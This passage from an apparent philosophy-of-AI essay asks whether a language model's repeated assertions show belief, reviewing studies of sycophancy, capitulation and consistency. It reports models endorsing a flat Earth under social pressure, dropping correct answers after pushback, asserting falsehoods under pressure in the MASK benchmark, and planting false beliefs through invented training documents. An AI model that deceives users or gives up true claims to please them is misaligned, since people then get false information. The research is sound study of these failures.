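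It could *retract* C, which leaves A, B and D. These are consistent, but the accusation has lost its support. Ben can ask "Why A?" again, and the model will then have to give a new reason or retract A too.

It could *reject the challenge* by replying that nobody has said how many werewolves there are. All four statements stay in the store, and Ben has to defend his assumption. This is a good answer if the rules leave the number open, but C and D still imply that Priya is a werewolf, so the model must be prepared to accuse her too.

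Or the model could *draw a distinction* by saying that Priya hardly ever speaks, whereas Dana talked constantly until the killing. It would then replace C with C′, "Only a werewolf would suddenly stop talking after a killing", and add its claims about how much the two women usually talk. This would make its commitment store consistent. Ben can test whether the distinction is just an excuse by naming another talkative player who fell silent. If the model makes a new exception for that player, it is protecting its conclusion rather than applying a principle.

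A model that was secretly the werewolf and wanted the village to vote Dana out could make all the same moves. It would then have the same commitments and at least as strong a reason to keep them consistent.

### Commitments and entitlements

The philosopher Robert Brandom distinguishes being committed to a claim from being *entitled* to it, which requires a justification the speaker can defend. When the model retracts C, it is still committed to its accusation but is no longer entitled to it. In Brandom's account, people in a conversation keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements. An assertion changes the score by making the speaker responsible for the claim and giving others the right to challenge her on it.

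The score includes consequences that the speaker hasn't acknowledged, and these depend on what else is true. In Brandom's example, "It's red" is a reason to think that a raspberry is ripe but that a blackberry isn't. Two scorekeepers with different background beliefs can therefore attribute different commitments to a speaker who says the same words. Ben, who thinks there is one werewolf, counts the model as committed to a contradiction, while a player who thinks there are two werewolves counts it as committed to accusing Priya.

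Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, kept score in this way over three prompts to Claude Sonnet in November 2025. When asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, the model recommended regulation instead, partly because such companions give "genuine comfort" to isolated people. Muhammad then asked it to reconsider using harsher terms, such as "manipulative targeting". It accepted that the harms were serious but kept its conclusion, arguing that governments regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. It didn't explain why exploiting lonely people should be treated the same way.

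In the last prompt, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions make people more withdrawn and damage their mental health. The model agreed that this would contradict the benefits it had described and make a ban easier to defend. But it never said its claim about comfort was false, and mostly wrote about what would follow "if the data showed" such harm. Muhammad concludes that the model was better at describing how a speaker should revise commitments than at revising its own.

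The vocabulary test supports this conclusion better than the test with the studies. In the latter, Muhammad made up the finding, and a careful expert might also respond by saying what would follow if it were true. A fairer test would supply real evidence and check whether the model still relied on the old claim several turns later. Muhammad accepts that three prompts make a narrow test and that the standard is strict, since people also play down their reversals by talking about nuance.

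### Software that keeps the store

Robinson and colleagues' program, Persuasio, keeps a commitment store for each debater. After each turn, a language model labels each sentence as one of the six moves. It also checks whether a new claim repeats something already in the store, and whether a concession or retraction gives up the debater's original position. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own.

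The researchers ran 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the UK. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine systems built from GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Each model competed in a plain version, a version that divided the work among several specialised agents, and a version that could also look up examples of political arguments. More than 3,000 people then compared excerpts and chose the more persuasive debater.

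From the results of the debates and from the readers' choices, Robinson and colleagues calculated two rankings. Both use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater a strength θ and sets the probability that debater i beats debater j at

exp(θᵢ)/(exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)).

Readers ranked the nine AI systems in the top nine places. In the ranking by debate results, a student came first and the systems placed between 2nd and 14th. The multi-agent GPT-4o with access to arguments, which readers ranked 1st, came 13th, and the student they ranked last came 10th.

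Robinson and colleagues see this as a gap between fluent rhetoric and sound argument. However, each AI debater judged for itself whether it had made a concession or retraction that lost the debate, so the ranking by results partly measures how readily a system gives in. The multi-agent versions also had instructions that ranked conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves, so they may have held their positions because of the instructions, whatever the quality of their arguments. The researchers didn't test whether the differences between the rankings could be due to chance.

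The debates illustrate how commitment can exist without belief. The researchers assigned the debaters a left-wing or right-wing position, and the students agreed to argue for both. A student could therefore build up opposite commitment stores in different debates without changing any political opinions. The models' stores are no better evidence of what the models believed.

To check whether a model's commitments fit together, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, used a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true. They gave models "case files" of facts and rules, such as the constraints on a meeting schedule, with about five related questions each. For each question, the model had to say whether the file implied a statement, ruled it out or left it open. A program translated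 the answers into formulas and built up the store

S = F ∧ c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₜ,

where F is the case file, ∧ means "and", and each c is the commitment from one answer. "Left open" adds nothing. If the formulas conflict, the solver picks out a group that can't be true together, and the model revises its latest answer or, if that fails, retracts earlier ones.

Averaged over five models, the solver raised the share of question sets with consistent answers from 52% to 91%, but the accuracy of single answers only from 77% to 81%. Step-by-step reasoning improved consistency much less. It raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 80% to 84% but its consistency only from 56% to 60%. With the solver, the model's consistency was 94%.

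Salla and colleagues call the accumulated formula a "belief state", though it is a commitment store in Hamblin's sense. Much of its consistency comes from their solver, so the improvement reflects the model and solver together and isn't evidence that the model has coherent beliefs. The contradictions in the baseline are also weaker evidence against belief than they seem, because the model answered each question separately, and if each instance is a separate believer, none of them contradicted itself.

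Making commitments consistent can also make them less accurate. In the Werewolf example, Salla and colleagues' procedure would first try to change the model's latest commitment, which is D. Removing D makes the store consistent, but D is true, since Priya did say nothing. The false commitment is C, the sweeping claim about silence. Including the game's transcript in F would prevent this error, because the solver would treat Priya's silence as fixed.

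### An argument from commitment to belief

Some argumentation theorists define a belief as a commitment that a person really takes to be true, will defend against objections and relies on when deciding what to do. They infer beliefs from commitments by asking what best explains the things a person says. Applied to a model, this gives a *dialectical argument* for belief:

1. Believing p disposes a speaker to defend p, draw its consequences and drop what conflicts with it.
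2. The model does these things when someone challenges p.
3. Nothing explains this better than the model's believing p.
4. Therefore, the model believes p.

The argument needs its third premise because a disposition that accompanies belief can also occur without it. A defence barrister may do everything on the list without believing that her client is innocent. She answers objections, works out what else must be true if he was at home that night, and abandons any line of argument that contradicts his alibi. She may well do this better than a friend who sincerely believes him. But outside the courtroom she doesn't act as if he were innocent, and wouldn't, for example, leave him alone with her handbag.

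A model that plays a flat-Earther is more like an actor who improvises a character than one who recites Hamlet's lines. The improviser can answer anything until the scene ends. The actor reciting Hamlet has no answer to a heckler who questions Hamlet's reasoning, so she lacks the dispositions altogether.

A liar has an even stronger motive than an honest person to keep his commitment store consistent, since a contradiction could expose him. The first premise also holds only for sincere speakers. A murderer believes that he did it, but he is hardly disposed to defend that claim when the police raise it. An observer who applies the premise to a model must therefore assume that the model is sincere, which is much of what the argument was meant to establish.

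Advocates of the argument could strengthen it by adding that a believer also acts on p when nobody is discussing it. This excludes the barrister and most liars, and it agrees with what interpretationists and dispositionalists already require. But to support the second premise, an observer would then need evidence of decisions as well as a debate transcript, such as whether the clinic's model stops offering Friday appointments.

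The MASK benchmark tests whether models commit themselves to things they don't believe. It pressures a model to say something false, asks it separately what it takes to be true, and checks whether the two answers conflict. For example, a prompt might tell the clinic's model to reassure patients that nobody on the staff has flu, although its records show that two nurses do. If the model reassures a patient but reports the two cases in response to a neutral prompt, it has committed itself to something it seems not to believe. Even a firm defence of the reassurance would not be evidence that the model was sincere.

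The neutral answer is also a response to a prompt, so calling it the model's belief needs further support. A sceptic could say that the two prompts produced two characters, a loyal receptionist and a frank assistant, and that neither character's answer shows what the model believes. There is more reason to treat the neutral answer as the model's belief if it also predicts what the model does elsewhere. Smolin and Wilder provide some support for this. They found that the strongest models' stated probabilities predict those models' decisions, though they didn't test models under pressure to lie.

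### Do models defend their claims?

Piwek (2024) tested the second premise informally in *Are conversational large language models speakers?* by asking chatbots to multiply two large numbers and then challenging the result. Gemini always conceded, even when the user was clearly wrong. ChatGPT-4o offered to recalculate after every challenge. Piwek considers both responses appropriate for a machine but unlike those of a speaker who cares about her contribution to the conversation.

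Gemini's response counts against the second premise, since Gemini dropped a claim that only the user's assertion conflicted with. The case against ChatGPT-4o is weaker, because recalculating is a good way to defend the answer to a multiplication, and a person with a calculator might do the same. The trials show that the premise needs testing separately for each model and kind of claim, but they were brief and covered two chatbots from 2024, so they don't show how current models behave.

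Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, tested whether a model draws the consequences of what it says. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, and it said Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It went on to say that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was also in Berdychiv, and that a fan who wanted to visit the town where he married should go there. Frankish argues that nobody could have predicted these answers without attributing to the model the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. On an interpretationist view, which he adopts to give models the benefit of the doubt, it therefore had that belief. (In another trial, the answer was Paris.)

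But Frankish denies that the model asserted anything. An interpreter should attribute to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and he thinks a language model has no needs that informing or advising people would serve. We explain a chess computer's moves by supposing that it wants to play chess, without adding that it enjoys winning. In the same way, Frankish explains a chatbot's replies by a single desire to play what he calls the *chat game*. The player must respond to text as a cooperative human would, which normally means being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. On this view the chatbot has the belief but has made no commitment, which is the reverse of the barrister's case.

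He accepts the conclusion of the dialectical argument, but his account weakens the reasoning behind it. Instructions can change the rules of the chat game, for instance by asking for fiction. A model that defends p may then be making a suitable move in a game that doesn't require truth. Its defence is evidence of belief only if the rule of truthfulness applies, and the transcript may not show whether it does.

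Frankish's claim that models have only one desire is easier to accept for a system that only chats. He attributes more desires to people because their words are connected to much of their other behaviour. People also make commitments to themselves to use a claim as a premise and act on what follows. Someone who accepts that she should avoid a certain additive, and that a brand of crackers contains it, will not eat them. Frankish counts such commitments as a kind of belief and thinks that models can only imitate them. But a model that searches the web and books appointments does use its conclusions to take further actions, which makes the comparison with a parlour game less convincing. Frankish could reply that a booking is just another move in the game, but the game is then no longer purely verbal, because a booking changes a patient's diary.

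### Whether a model can be committed at all

Someone who shares Brandom's views might reject the second premise however well a model argued. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, relies on the difference between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with one. Children learn to make claims among people who hold them responsible for what they say and correct their mistakes. Training a model, in Sambrotta's view, only adjusts it to reproduce statistical patterns. A model that retracts a claim after a challenge would then be simulating a retraction. Sambrotta calls such outputs "degenerate speech acts" because they have the form of assertions but no agent takes on the commitment.

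If this objection is right, models have no commitments in Brandom's sense. They can still have commitments in Hamblin's sense, because his commitment stores record only which moves a speaker has made. They may also still have beliefs. A dispositionalist who defines belief by patterns of action and speech can accept that a model simulates assertion and still ask whether it shows those patterns. The objection therefore counts more against the claim that a model is responsible for what it says than against the claim that it believes what it says.

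Sambrotta considers whether a chatbot might assert things on someone else's behalf, as a spokesman does, but rejects this because ordinary chatbot conversations have no identifiable person or organisation behind them. A clinic that uses a model to answer patients' questions seems to be an exception. If the model tells a patient that the clinic is open on Fridays and she finds the door locked, she can reasonably complain to the clinic. The commitment would then belong to the clinic and would not be evidence of what the model believes.

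In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues on moral grounds that current models can't make assertions. He uses "assertion" to mean giving one's word in a way that passes on knowledge, which he thinks requires the ability to cooperate with the listener. Cooperation requires respect, a disposition to take the listener's goals properly into account and get things right for her. In a joint activity, people owe respect to anyone who shows it to them. He maintains that people don't owe language models this respect, and infers that the models lack it themselves.

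Liars aren't a counterexample, since they can cooperate even when they choose not to. A critic could question the inference from what people owe a model to what it can do. A system might reliably take a patient's goals into account without having any moral claim on her. Almotahari replies that a state without this moral significance would not be respect, or even a good substitute for it. That reply may support his narrow sense of "assertion", but it isn't relevant to whether a model takes p to be true. He allows that a defender of AI assertion could give up the claim that models have beliefs and still insist that models pass on information much as people do.

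### Moore's paradox and the rules of assertion

A logic solver would not detect the conflict in Moore's sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." A commitment store that contains both halves is logically consistent, but a speaker who asserts the first half presents herself as believing it, and the second half denies that she does.

A chat model can easily end up with such a store. If developers have trained it to say that it has no beliefs, it may tell a user that Paris is the capital of France and, two turns later, that it doesn't believe anything. The user could treat the denial as a retraction, but then the model ought to stop relying on the claim about Paris. If it keeps planning her trip to the French capital as a trip to Paris, it is still committed to that claim.

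Zheng and colleagues used Moore's paradox to test whether models understand what assertion requires of a speaker. In every model family, the models accepted reworded Moorean sentences, and ones with extra material between the two halves, no more often than the original, so they weren't just recognising a familiar string of words. They accepted the sentence much more often when Robin, the fictional speaker, only read its first half from a worksheet in class. But when she said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" in the same classroom, acceptance fell by 4 percentage points with reasoning and rose by 10 without it. The classroom setting therefore raised acceptance mainly when Robin was only reading.

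Philosophers disagree about what entitles someone to assert a claim. Under a *belief norm*, she should assert only what she believes, and under a *justification norm*, only what she has proper justification for. The two norms differ when someone can't believe what her evidence supports. Suppose Robin has seen inspection results showing that a glass skywalk is safe, but still can't believe it. The justification norm allows her to say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." The belief norm forbids this. When Zheng and colleagues asked what Robin might say in various situations, answers from the Qwen and Gemma models and Claude Haiku fit the belief norm better. Answers from the K2 models with reasoning fit both norms about equally.

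A listener who understood the norm would use it to work backwards from Robin's words to her state of mind:

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s).

Here P(s) is how likely state s was before she spoke, S(u | s) is the probability that a speaker in that state would say u, and L(s | u) is how likely the state is after she says u. If a speaker in some state would never say u, then S is zero and the listener should rule that state out. The models often failed to do this, and reasoning made them fail more often. Without reasoning, the model families accepted between 2% and 34% of the states in which, according to their own answers, Robin would not have said the Moorean sentence. With reasoning, they accepted between 27% and 58%.

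The models therefore show considerable knowledge of the rules of assertion but don't apply them consistently when they interpret someone else. The study doesn't test whether the models follow those rules themselves. A model could judge Robin perfectly and still assert things it doesn't believe, or misjudge Robin and assert only what it believes.

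## When repeated commitments are evidence of belief

Suppose a model playing Werewolf accuses Dana in five successive turns. If each accusation is separate evidence that the model believes she is the werewolf, five are much stronger evidence than one, but if the last four only copy the first, they add nothing.

### How much five assertions are worth

Suppose that the model is three times as likely to accuse Dana if it believes she is the werewolf as if it doesn't, and that an observer starts with even odds on whether it believes this. One accusation multiplies the odds by three, which gives 3 to 1, or 75%. Five independent accusations multiply them by

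3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243,

which gives 243 to 1, or 99.6%. But five copies of one accusation leave the probability at 75%, because the copies would have followed the first whether or not the model believed it.

Most repetition falls between these extremes. When every pair of n measurements has the same correlation r, statisticians calculate an *effective sample size*, the number of independent measurements that would be equally informative about the average:

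n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

If the correlation r between n assertions is 0, all n count as independent evidence, and if r is 1, they count as one. With a correlation of 0.5, ten assertions count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred count as just under two. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured r for the claims a model repeats in an argument. Smolin and Wilder found a correlation of about 0.5 within a line of reasoning, but it was between probability estimates.

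Repetition can sometimes weaken the evidence. Suppose models that believe a claim assert it 90% of the time. Among models that don't believe it, developers have trained 30% to assert it every time, and the other 70% never assert it. A single assertion is three times as likely from a believer as from a non-believer (0.9/0.3), so it raises a 50% prior probability of belief to 75%. The probability of five assertions out of five is about 0.59 (0.9⁵) for a believer, but still 0.3 for a non-believer. The ratio falls to about two, so the same prior rises only to 66%. More repetition of the same kind can't rule out a trained script, because a script would also produce a perfect record.

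### Other reasons for repetition

A model may repeat a claim for at least four reasons that don't require it to believe the claim. It would stop making the claim in different circumstances depending on the reason.

| Explanation | Where the claim should recur | Where it should disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Copying its own earlier text | Later in the same conversation | In a new conversation |
| Agreeing with the user | With users who accept the claim | With users who dispute it |
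| Following an instruction | While the instruction is in the context window | After someone removes the instruction |
| A trained refusal or stock reply | In answers to the kind of question used in training | In other tasks where the claim matters |

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, provide evidence that models copy verdicts already in the transcript. They asked current models for verdicts on 240 short moral stories, many times each. They then inserted a verdict into the model's side of the transcript and asked again, without any objection from the user. If a model's verdicts on a story had varied, they inserted the less common one. The models returned to their more common verdict only 53% as often as they would have if they had ignored the transcript. When the inserted verdict came with reasons, this fell to about 40% or less. A few sentences in the context window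 therefore made models repeat verdicts they would normally have given only occasionally.

A model's earlier answers can also gradually bring its later ones into agreement. In *From Drift to Coherence*, models answered one question repeatedly, and their probabilities wandered at first, then settled without any new evidence. An observer who saw only the later answers might mistake the settled probabilities for a view the model had held from the start.

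A supportive user can have a similar effect. Huang and Zhang planted each model's less common verdict in the conversation, and when the user endorsed it, eight of ten models withdrew it less often. If the other players in a game of Werewolf all agree that Dana is guilty, the model's tenth accusation of her may mainly be evidence of what those players think.

When narrating fiction, a model can keep commitments because it was instructed to, without believing them. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), Ma, Yan and colleagues had models narrate interactive stories based on 100 films while another model, playing a character, tried to bypass the plot. The narrator had to respect what it had already established, so a locked door had to stay locked until somebody opened it. The best model, GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns without a detected conflict in only 42% of games. But even a model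 that kept the door locked for all 20 turns could do so by following its instructions, without believing that the door existed.

Training can make a model stand by its answers in every conversation. OpenAI reports training GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and Anthropic describes synthetic data for training how Claude Opus 4.7 responds to pushback. Such training may improve a model's answers, but it can also lead the model to defend them regardless of the particular claim.

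### Twenty turns against the obvious

People give up some beliefs more easily than others. Someone who hears that a friend has moved out of Germany will usually accept it, but few people would decide that the Earth is flat because they lost an argument. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) define a *core belief* as one on which so many others depend that giving it up would force changes throughout a person's picture of the world. A person can be certain of what she had for breakfast, but that isn't a core belief because almost nothing depends on it. Sokol and colleagues expect people to keep a core belief even when they can't answer an argument against it, and they tested whether models do the same.

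They chose five claims: the Earth is round, the Apollo landings happened, Madrid is the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and eight successors available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each conversation started with a false statement, such as "The Earth is flat", which the model rejected. Up to 20 turns of pressure followed, each with a different move. The researchers call the design an *adversarial dialogue tree* because a challenge can build on the model's last reply. It uses four kinds of challenge:

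- *Epistemic* challenges tell the model that it has only learned patterns from data it can't check, so it doesn't really know the claim.
- *Relational* challenges present agreement as a matter of friendship or trust.
- *Concession exploitation* turns the model's earlier admissions against it. If it accepted a 50% probability for one claim, for instance, the user demands the same for the next.
- *Meta-argumentative* challenges describe the model's way of arguing as a series of evasions.

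None of them offers evidence against the claim. The researchers ran each combination of model and claim five times, in fresh conversations at temperature zero. They counted a model as capitulating if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement about the true one. They didn't count a model that said it wasn't certain but still affirmed the claim.

All the October models gave in, typically within three to eight turns, and relational pressure was enough to sway each of them. After a user asked GPT-4o to trust his judgement over its own, it said the Earth was flat and described a sun circling overhead like a lamp.

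The February models were much harder to talk out of their claims. Some pointed out the contradiction the user was trying to create and rejected the premise behind it. They kept their answers when the user rephrased the challenge or threatened to end the conversation, and they sometimes failed the task rather than give up the claim. But Sokol and colleagues eventually got each of these models to give in too. Typically, a model conceded that its confidence was only a product of its training data, then accepted that this undermined the particular claim, and then withdrew it. The most resistant models gave in only after the user had described their habits of argument to them.

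Sokol and colleagues conclude that the five claims didn't function as core beliefs under these conditions. The models defended the claims while they had rebuttals and gave way when they had none left, as people do with contested opinions. The researchers don't conclude that the models have no core beliefs.

### What one capitulation shows

Even this cautious conclusion depends on a severe scoring rule. A model counts as capitulating on a claim if it does so in at least one of the five runs. If it gives in with probability q in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one capitulation is

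1 − (1 − q)⁵.

A model that held firm in 80% of conversations would therefore have a 67% chance of being counted as capitulating. Sokol and colleagues don't report how often each outcome occurred, so we can't tell this model from one that always gives in. The runs may also not have been independent. At temperature zero, five runs of the same script can be nearly identical, and five capitulations might then be little more evidence than one.

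Counting suspended judgement as capitulation is also questionable. A model that suspends judgement about the shape of the Earth because it can't rule out that all its training data is wrong has accepted a familiar sceptical argument. A philosophy student might accept the same argument in a seminar and still rely on the Earth being round when planning a trip. The published results combine such replies with plain assertions that the Earth is flat.

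The study also includes no peripheral claims for comparison. If a model gave up "the clinic is closed on Fridays" after one turn and "the Earth is round" after fifteen, the claim about the Earth would be more resistant to pressure, even though the model abandoned both. To show that models treat the two kinds of claim alike, researchers would have to put both under the same pressure.

Sokol and colleagues also did not test people. They predict that people would more often say something like "I can't answer your argument, but the Earth is still round". None of the models said this when they gave in, which is the most suggestive result in the study because it shows how the models failed as well as that they failed. But people also humour a persistent companion, and without a human comparison nobody knows how many would hold out for 20 turns.

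Finally, the script instructs the model to state the false claim plainly and without caveats. The researchers told models not to accept the claim only as a hypothesis, and they excluded replies labelled as hypothetical, but a model can play along without saying so. GPT-4o's description of a lamp-like sun could be a sincere account of a flat Earth or storytelling. An unrelated request, such as planning a flight from Sydney to Santiago, would help distinguish the two. It would also help to know whether models later returned to the truth. The paper is unclear on this, since it describes the dialogues in one place as continuing for all 20 turns and in another as stopping at the first capitulation.

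The experiment shows that a model can reject a falsehood emphatically, give good reasons for several turns, and then change its answer without any evidence. The number of turns a model has defended a claim is therefore a poor guide to whether it will defend it in the next turn.

### Ordinary pushback

Most users challenge a model by asking "Are you sure?" or suggesting another answer, not by arguing for 20 turns about whether it can know anything. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers, depending on the model, and a false counter-claim changed between 15% and 34%. But *Not One Belief* (2026) points out that a counter-claim both expresses disagreement and gives the model a different answer to adopt.

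Huang and Zhang tested these two kinds of pressure separately on eleven models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model for its verdict again, with and without a line of pushback, and subtracted the rate of changed verdicts without pushback from the rate with it. When a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict on the moral stories 38 percentage points more often. When the user only doubted the verdict, the increase was 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, doubt had more effect (22 points) than the opposite opinion (13 points). Across ten of the models, the rankings by susceptibility to opinions and to doubt were almost uncorrelated. A self-report such as "I don't bow to pressure" is therefore too vague to test unless we specify the kind of pressure.

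The effect also depended on how settled the verdict was. Huang and Zhang had first asked for each verdict 21 times. Pushback moved the models nearly 40 points more on stories where a substantial minority of those verdicts disagreed with the rest than where all 21 matched. This is evidence that firmness reflects something like a degree of belief. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes a similar standard, that a model should not defer more often when its confidence is high than when it is low, however deferential it is overall. Sokol and colleagues' study does not make this comparison within a model.

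Even unanimous verdicts could be easy to change, however. On stories where all 21 of its verdicts matched, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 17.5 percentage points more often after the user stated the opposite opinion. Similarly, *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that models could answer a factual question identically every time and then stop giving that answer after mild interference from the surrounding text.

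The moral stories have no agreed answers, so a model that changes its verdict might have reconsidered sensibly. Huang and Zhang therefore also gave six models arithmetic problems in which two counters change from round to round. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out a calculation in 15% of replies without pushback, but in 70% to 91% of replies to most of the polite challenges, and these recalculations usually led to the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answers without recalculating, and when given an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Counting changed answers would treat both models as yielding to the user, although Sonnet 4.6 was often correcting itself.

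Smaller models seem to gain less from being challenged. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), pushback made a Qwen and a Llama model abandon 42% and 43% of their correct answers, but corrected only 13% and 14% of their wrong ones. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the harm, because a model that abandons a wrong answer can replace it with another wrong answer.

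### Restating a commitment without keeping it

A model's correct restatement of a commitment after a long conversation is not safe evidence that the commitment still holds, as Zhu and Yuan (2026) show in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*. In their dialogues, a user sets a standing rule, such as exactly three bullet points in every reply, then asks questions that encourage breaking it. The researchers checked replies at five points between the third and the twelfth turn. Whenever a reply broke the rule, they asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, to state the rule.

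Seven models produced 79 failures in 875 tests. In 70 of those failures (89%), the model could still state the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 43 of the 70, but the share was still 84% (27 of 32) among the other models. Most models rarely failed, and DeepSeek V4 Flash never did. The scoring also counted a reply as a failure if it obeyed the rule but didn't properly answer the question, so some failures may not have broken the rule.

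Some of the failures may also have been mistakes in carrying out the rules. In longer dialogues of up to 50 turns, the models could always recall numerical rules but sometimes broke them, and all five such failures in the longest dialogues involved counting within the reply. A person who promises to write exactly 100 words and writes 104 hasn't abandoned the promise. Still, a user who only asked the model to state the rule would have found nothing wrong. The same could happen with a claim about the world, as when the clinic's model offers appointments on the day it says the clinic is closed.

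Retracted commitments can continue to influence a model's choices. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, studied eight open models in conversations where a user changes a detail of a request, for example from Tuesday to Thursday. They blocked the model's access to the place where the user had mentioned the old value and measured the effect on its choice between the two values. On average, the old mention had a little under half the influence it had when it was current. Four turns after the change, half the models depended more on the old mention than on the new one, although they could also have picked up the new value from later text.

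A retraction removes a claim from the speaker's commitment store but leaves its words in the context window. If a model withdraws an accusation against Dana and repeats it three turns later, it may have reconsidered, or the old accusation may still be influencing its replies. Dokme and Heck found cases in which a model seemed to represent the right detail and favour the right value but left it out of its search.

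*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters et al., ACL 2026) examines whether a model's belief stays the same as its context grows. Most consistency tests use questions with one right answer, so a capable model can look consistent by solving the problem again each time. Tsujimura and colleagues removed that advantage by writing multiple-choice questions on which any option is correct. Size alone didn't improve consistency, but further training on code and mathematics did. The models with this training also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues infer that consistent beliefs and superficially consistent text don't necessarily go together. If so, a model's orderly list of commitments is weak evidence that its beliefs have stayed the same.

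### Conditions for repetition to count

Repetition is better evidence of belief in situations where the rival explanations predict that the claim will disappear. An observer can design such situations.

The simplest approach is to ask in fresh conversations, where the model has no earlier answer to copy. This should also lower the correlation between answers, so ten short conversations will usually be more informative than ten turns of one. The conversations still share the same weights, and perhaps the same instructions from the developer. The model may still believe a claim that appears in those instructions. The text "The clinic is closed on Fridays" gives the model a reason to believe the claim, whereas "Tell patients that the clinic is closed on Fridays" may only give it a reason to say so.

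*Paraphrase* helps to expose stock replies. The new questions should change more than a few words, and some should require "no" where others require "yes". Huang and Zhang asked both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable, so that "no" meant opposite things. Under pressure, models often moved towards "no" in both versions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this bias grew by 26 percentage points when the user claimed to be certain. Anyone who had asked only one version could have mistaken the bias towards "no" for a change of opinion. Xu, Zhao and colleagues go beyond rewording by checking the model's answers to questions about neighbouring facts.

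An assertion is also stronger evidence of belief if a model that didn't believe it would have had a reason to say something else. Suppose that when the user doesn't object, a model asserts a claim 90% of the time if it believes it and 30% of the time if it doesn't, a ratio of three. If the user clearly wants to hear the opposite, the rates might fall to 70% and 10%, a ratio of seven. One assertion against the user's wishes is then nearly as strong evidence as two independent assertions made without objection, which have a combined ratio of nine.

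It is less clear what a model can lose by keeping a claim. It has no salary or reputation, so the best candidates are things its training has made it pursue, such as the user's approval or the completion of a task. The newer models in Sokol and colleagues' study sometimes gave up both to keep a claim. But developers can also train a model to resist objections, and it then gives up little by disagreeing. Claude Opus 5 didn't change its verdicts under pushback on Huang and Zhang's moral stories, whether or not its earlier verdicts had been unanimous. Its firmness could come from settled views or from training in how to treat objections.

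The claim should also appear in *unprompted use*, when the model draws conclusions or acts on a task that doesn't mention it. This is a much stronger test than a direct question. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses Schwitzgebel's condition that answers to direct questions be consistent, and also checks whether models accept what follows from their answers. But it warns that even this consistency may not extend beyond question-answering.

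In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the normal temperature is 350°F). They used persuasive prompts, direct edits to the weights, and training on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true. Then they gave the model tasks in which the claim mattered but nobody asked about it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

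Both the models given the claim in a prompt and the models trained on documents used it in these tasks. But the prompted models often dropped it when the researchers told them to answer according to what they really believed, or had another model argue against it for four turns. The document-trained models usually kept it, except for some of the most blatant falsehoods. One that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Using a claim in one kind of task is therefore not enough to show that a model believes it, and an observer should look for its use in several.

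It is especially informative when document-trained models defend the claim, because they were trained on texts such as news articles and textbooks and had no practice at resisting a user. Sturgeon and colleagues applied a similar idea to models playing characters. They followed a false claim with a question whose answer should depend on whether the model believed the claim or was merely stating it. A judge decided whether the answer fitted the claim, contradicted it or hedged.

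Slocum and colleagues' debates also show a problem with rewarding firmness. The opposing model was right and pointed out real contradictions, but a model that ignored them all would have scored best for robustness.

### Why stubbornness is not enough

A believer should revise its beliefs in response to good evidence, but not in response to mere pressure. Suppose one model drops its accusation against Dana in 2% of games when the other players protest, and in 3% of games when someone reveals her card, which shows she is a villager. A second model drops it in 20% of games after protests and in 95% after seeing the card. The first model is much firmer, but its accusation barely depends on the evidence about Dana. The second model is too easily swayed by protests, but its accusation depends heavily on that evidence, as a belief should.

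*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four small open models revised their answers under pressure from a user and in response to evidence. When a model gave a right answer, a user suggested a wrong one and asked whether it was sure. When it gave a wrong answer, the researchers showed it a reference note with relevant evidence. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 71% of its right answers under pressure and corrected 61% of its wrong ones after reading the note. Qwen3 8B revised its answers much more selectively, abandoning only 17% of its right answers and correcting 54% of its wrong ones.

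All four models corrected fewer answers when the same note appeared as the user's own opinion. This may be reasonable, since a reference work is usually more reliable than a stranger. It also shows that what a user says can be both evidence and pressure.

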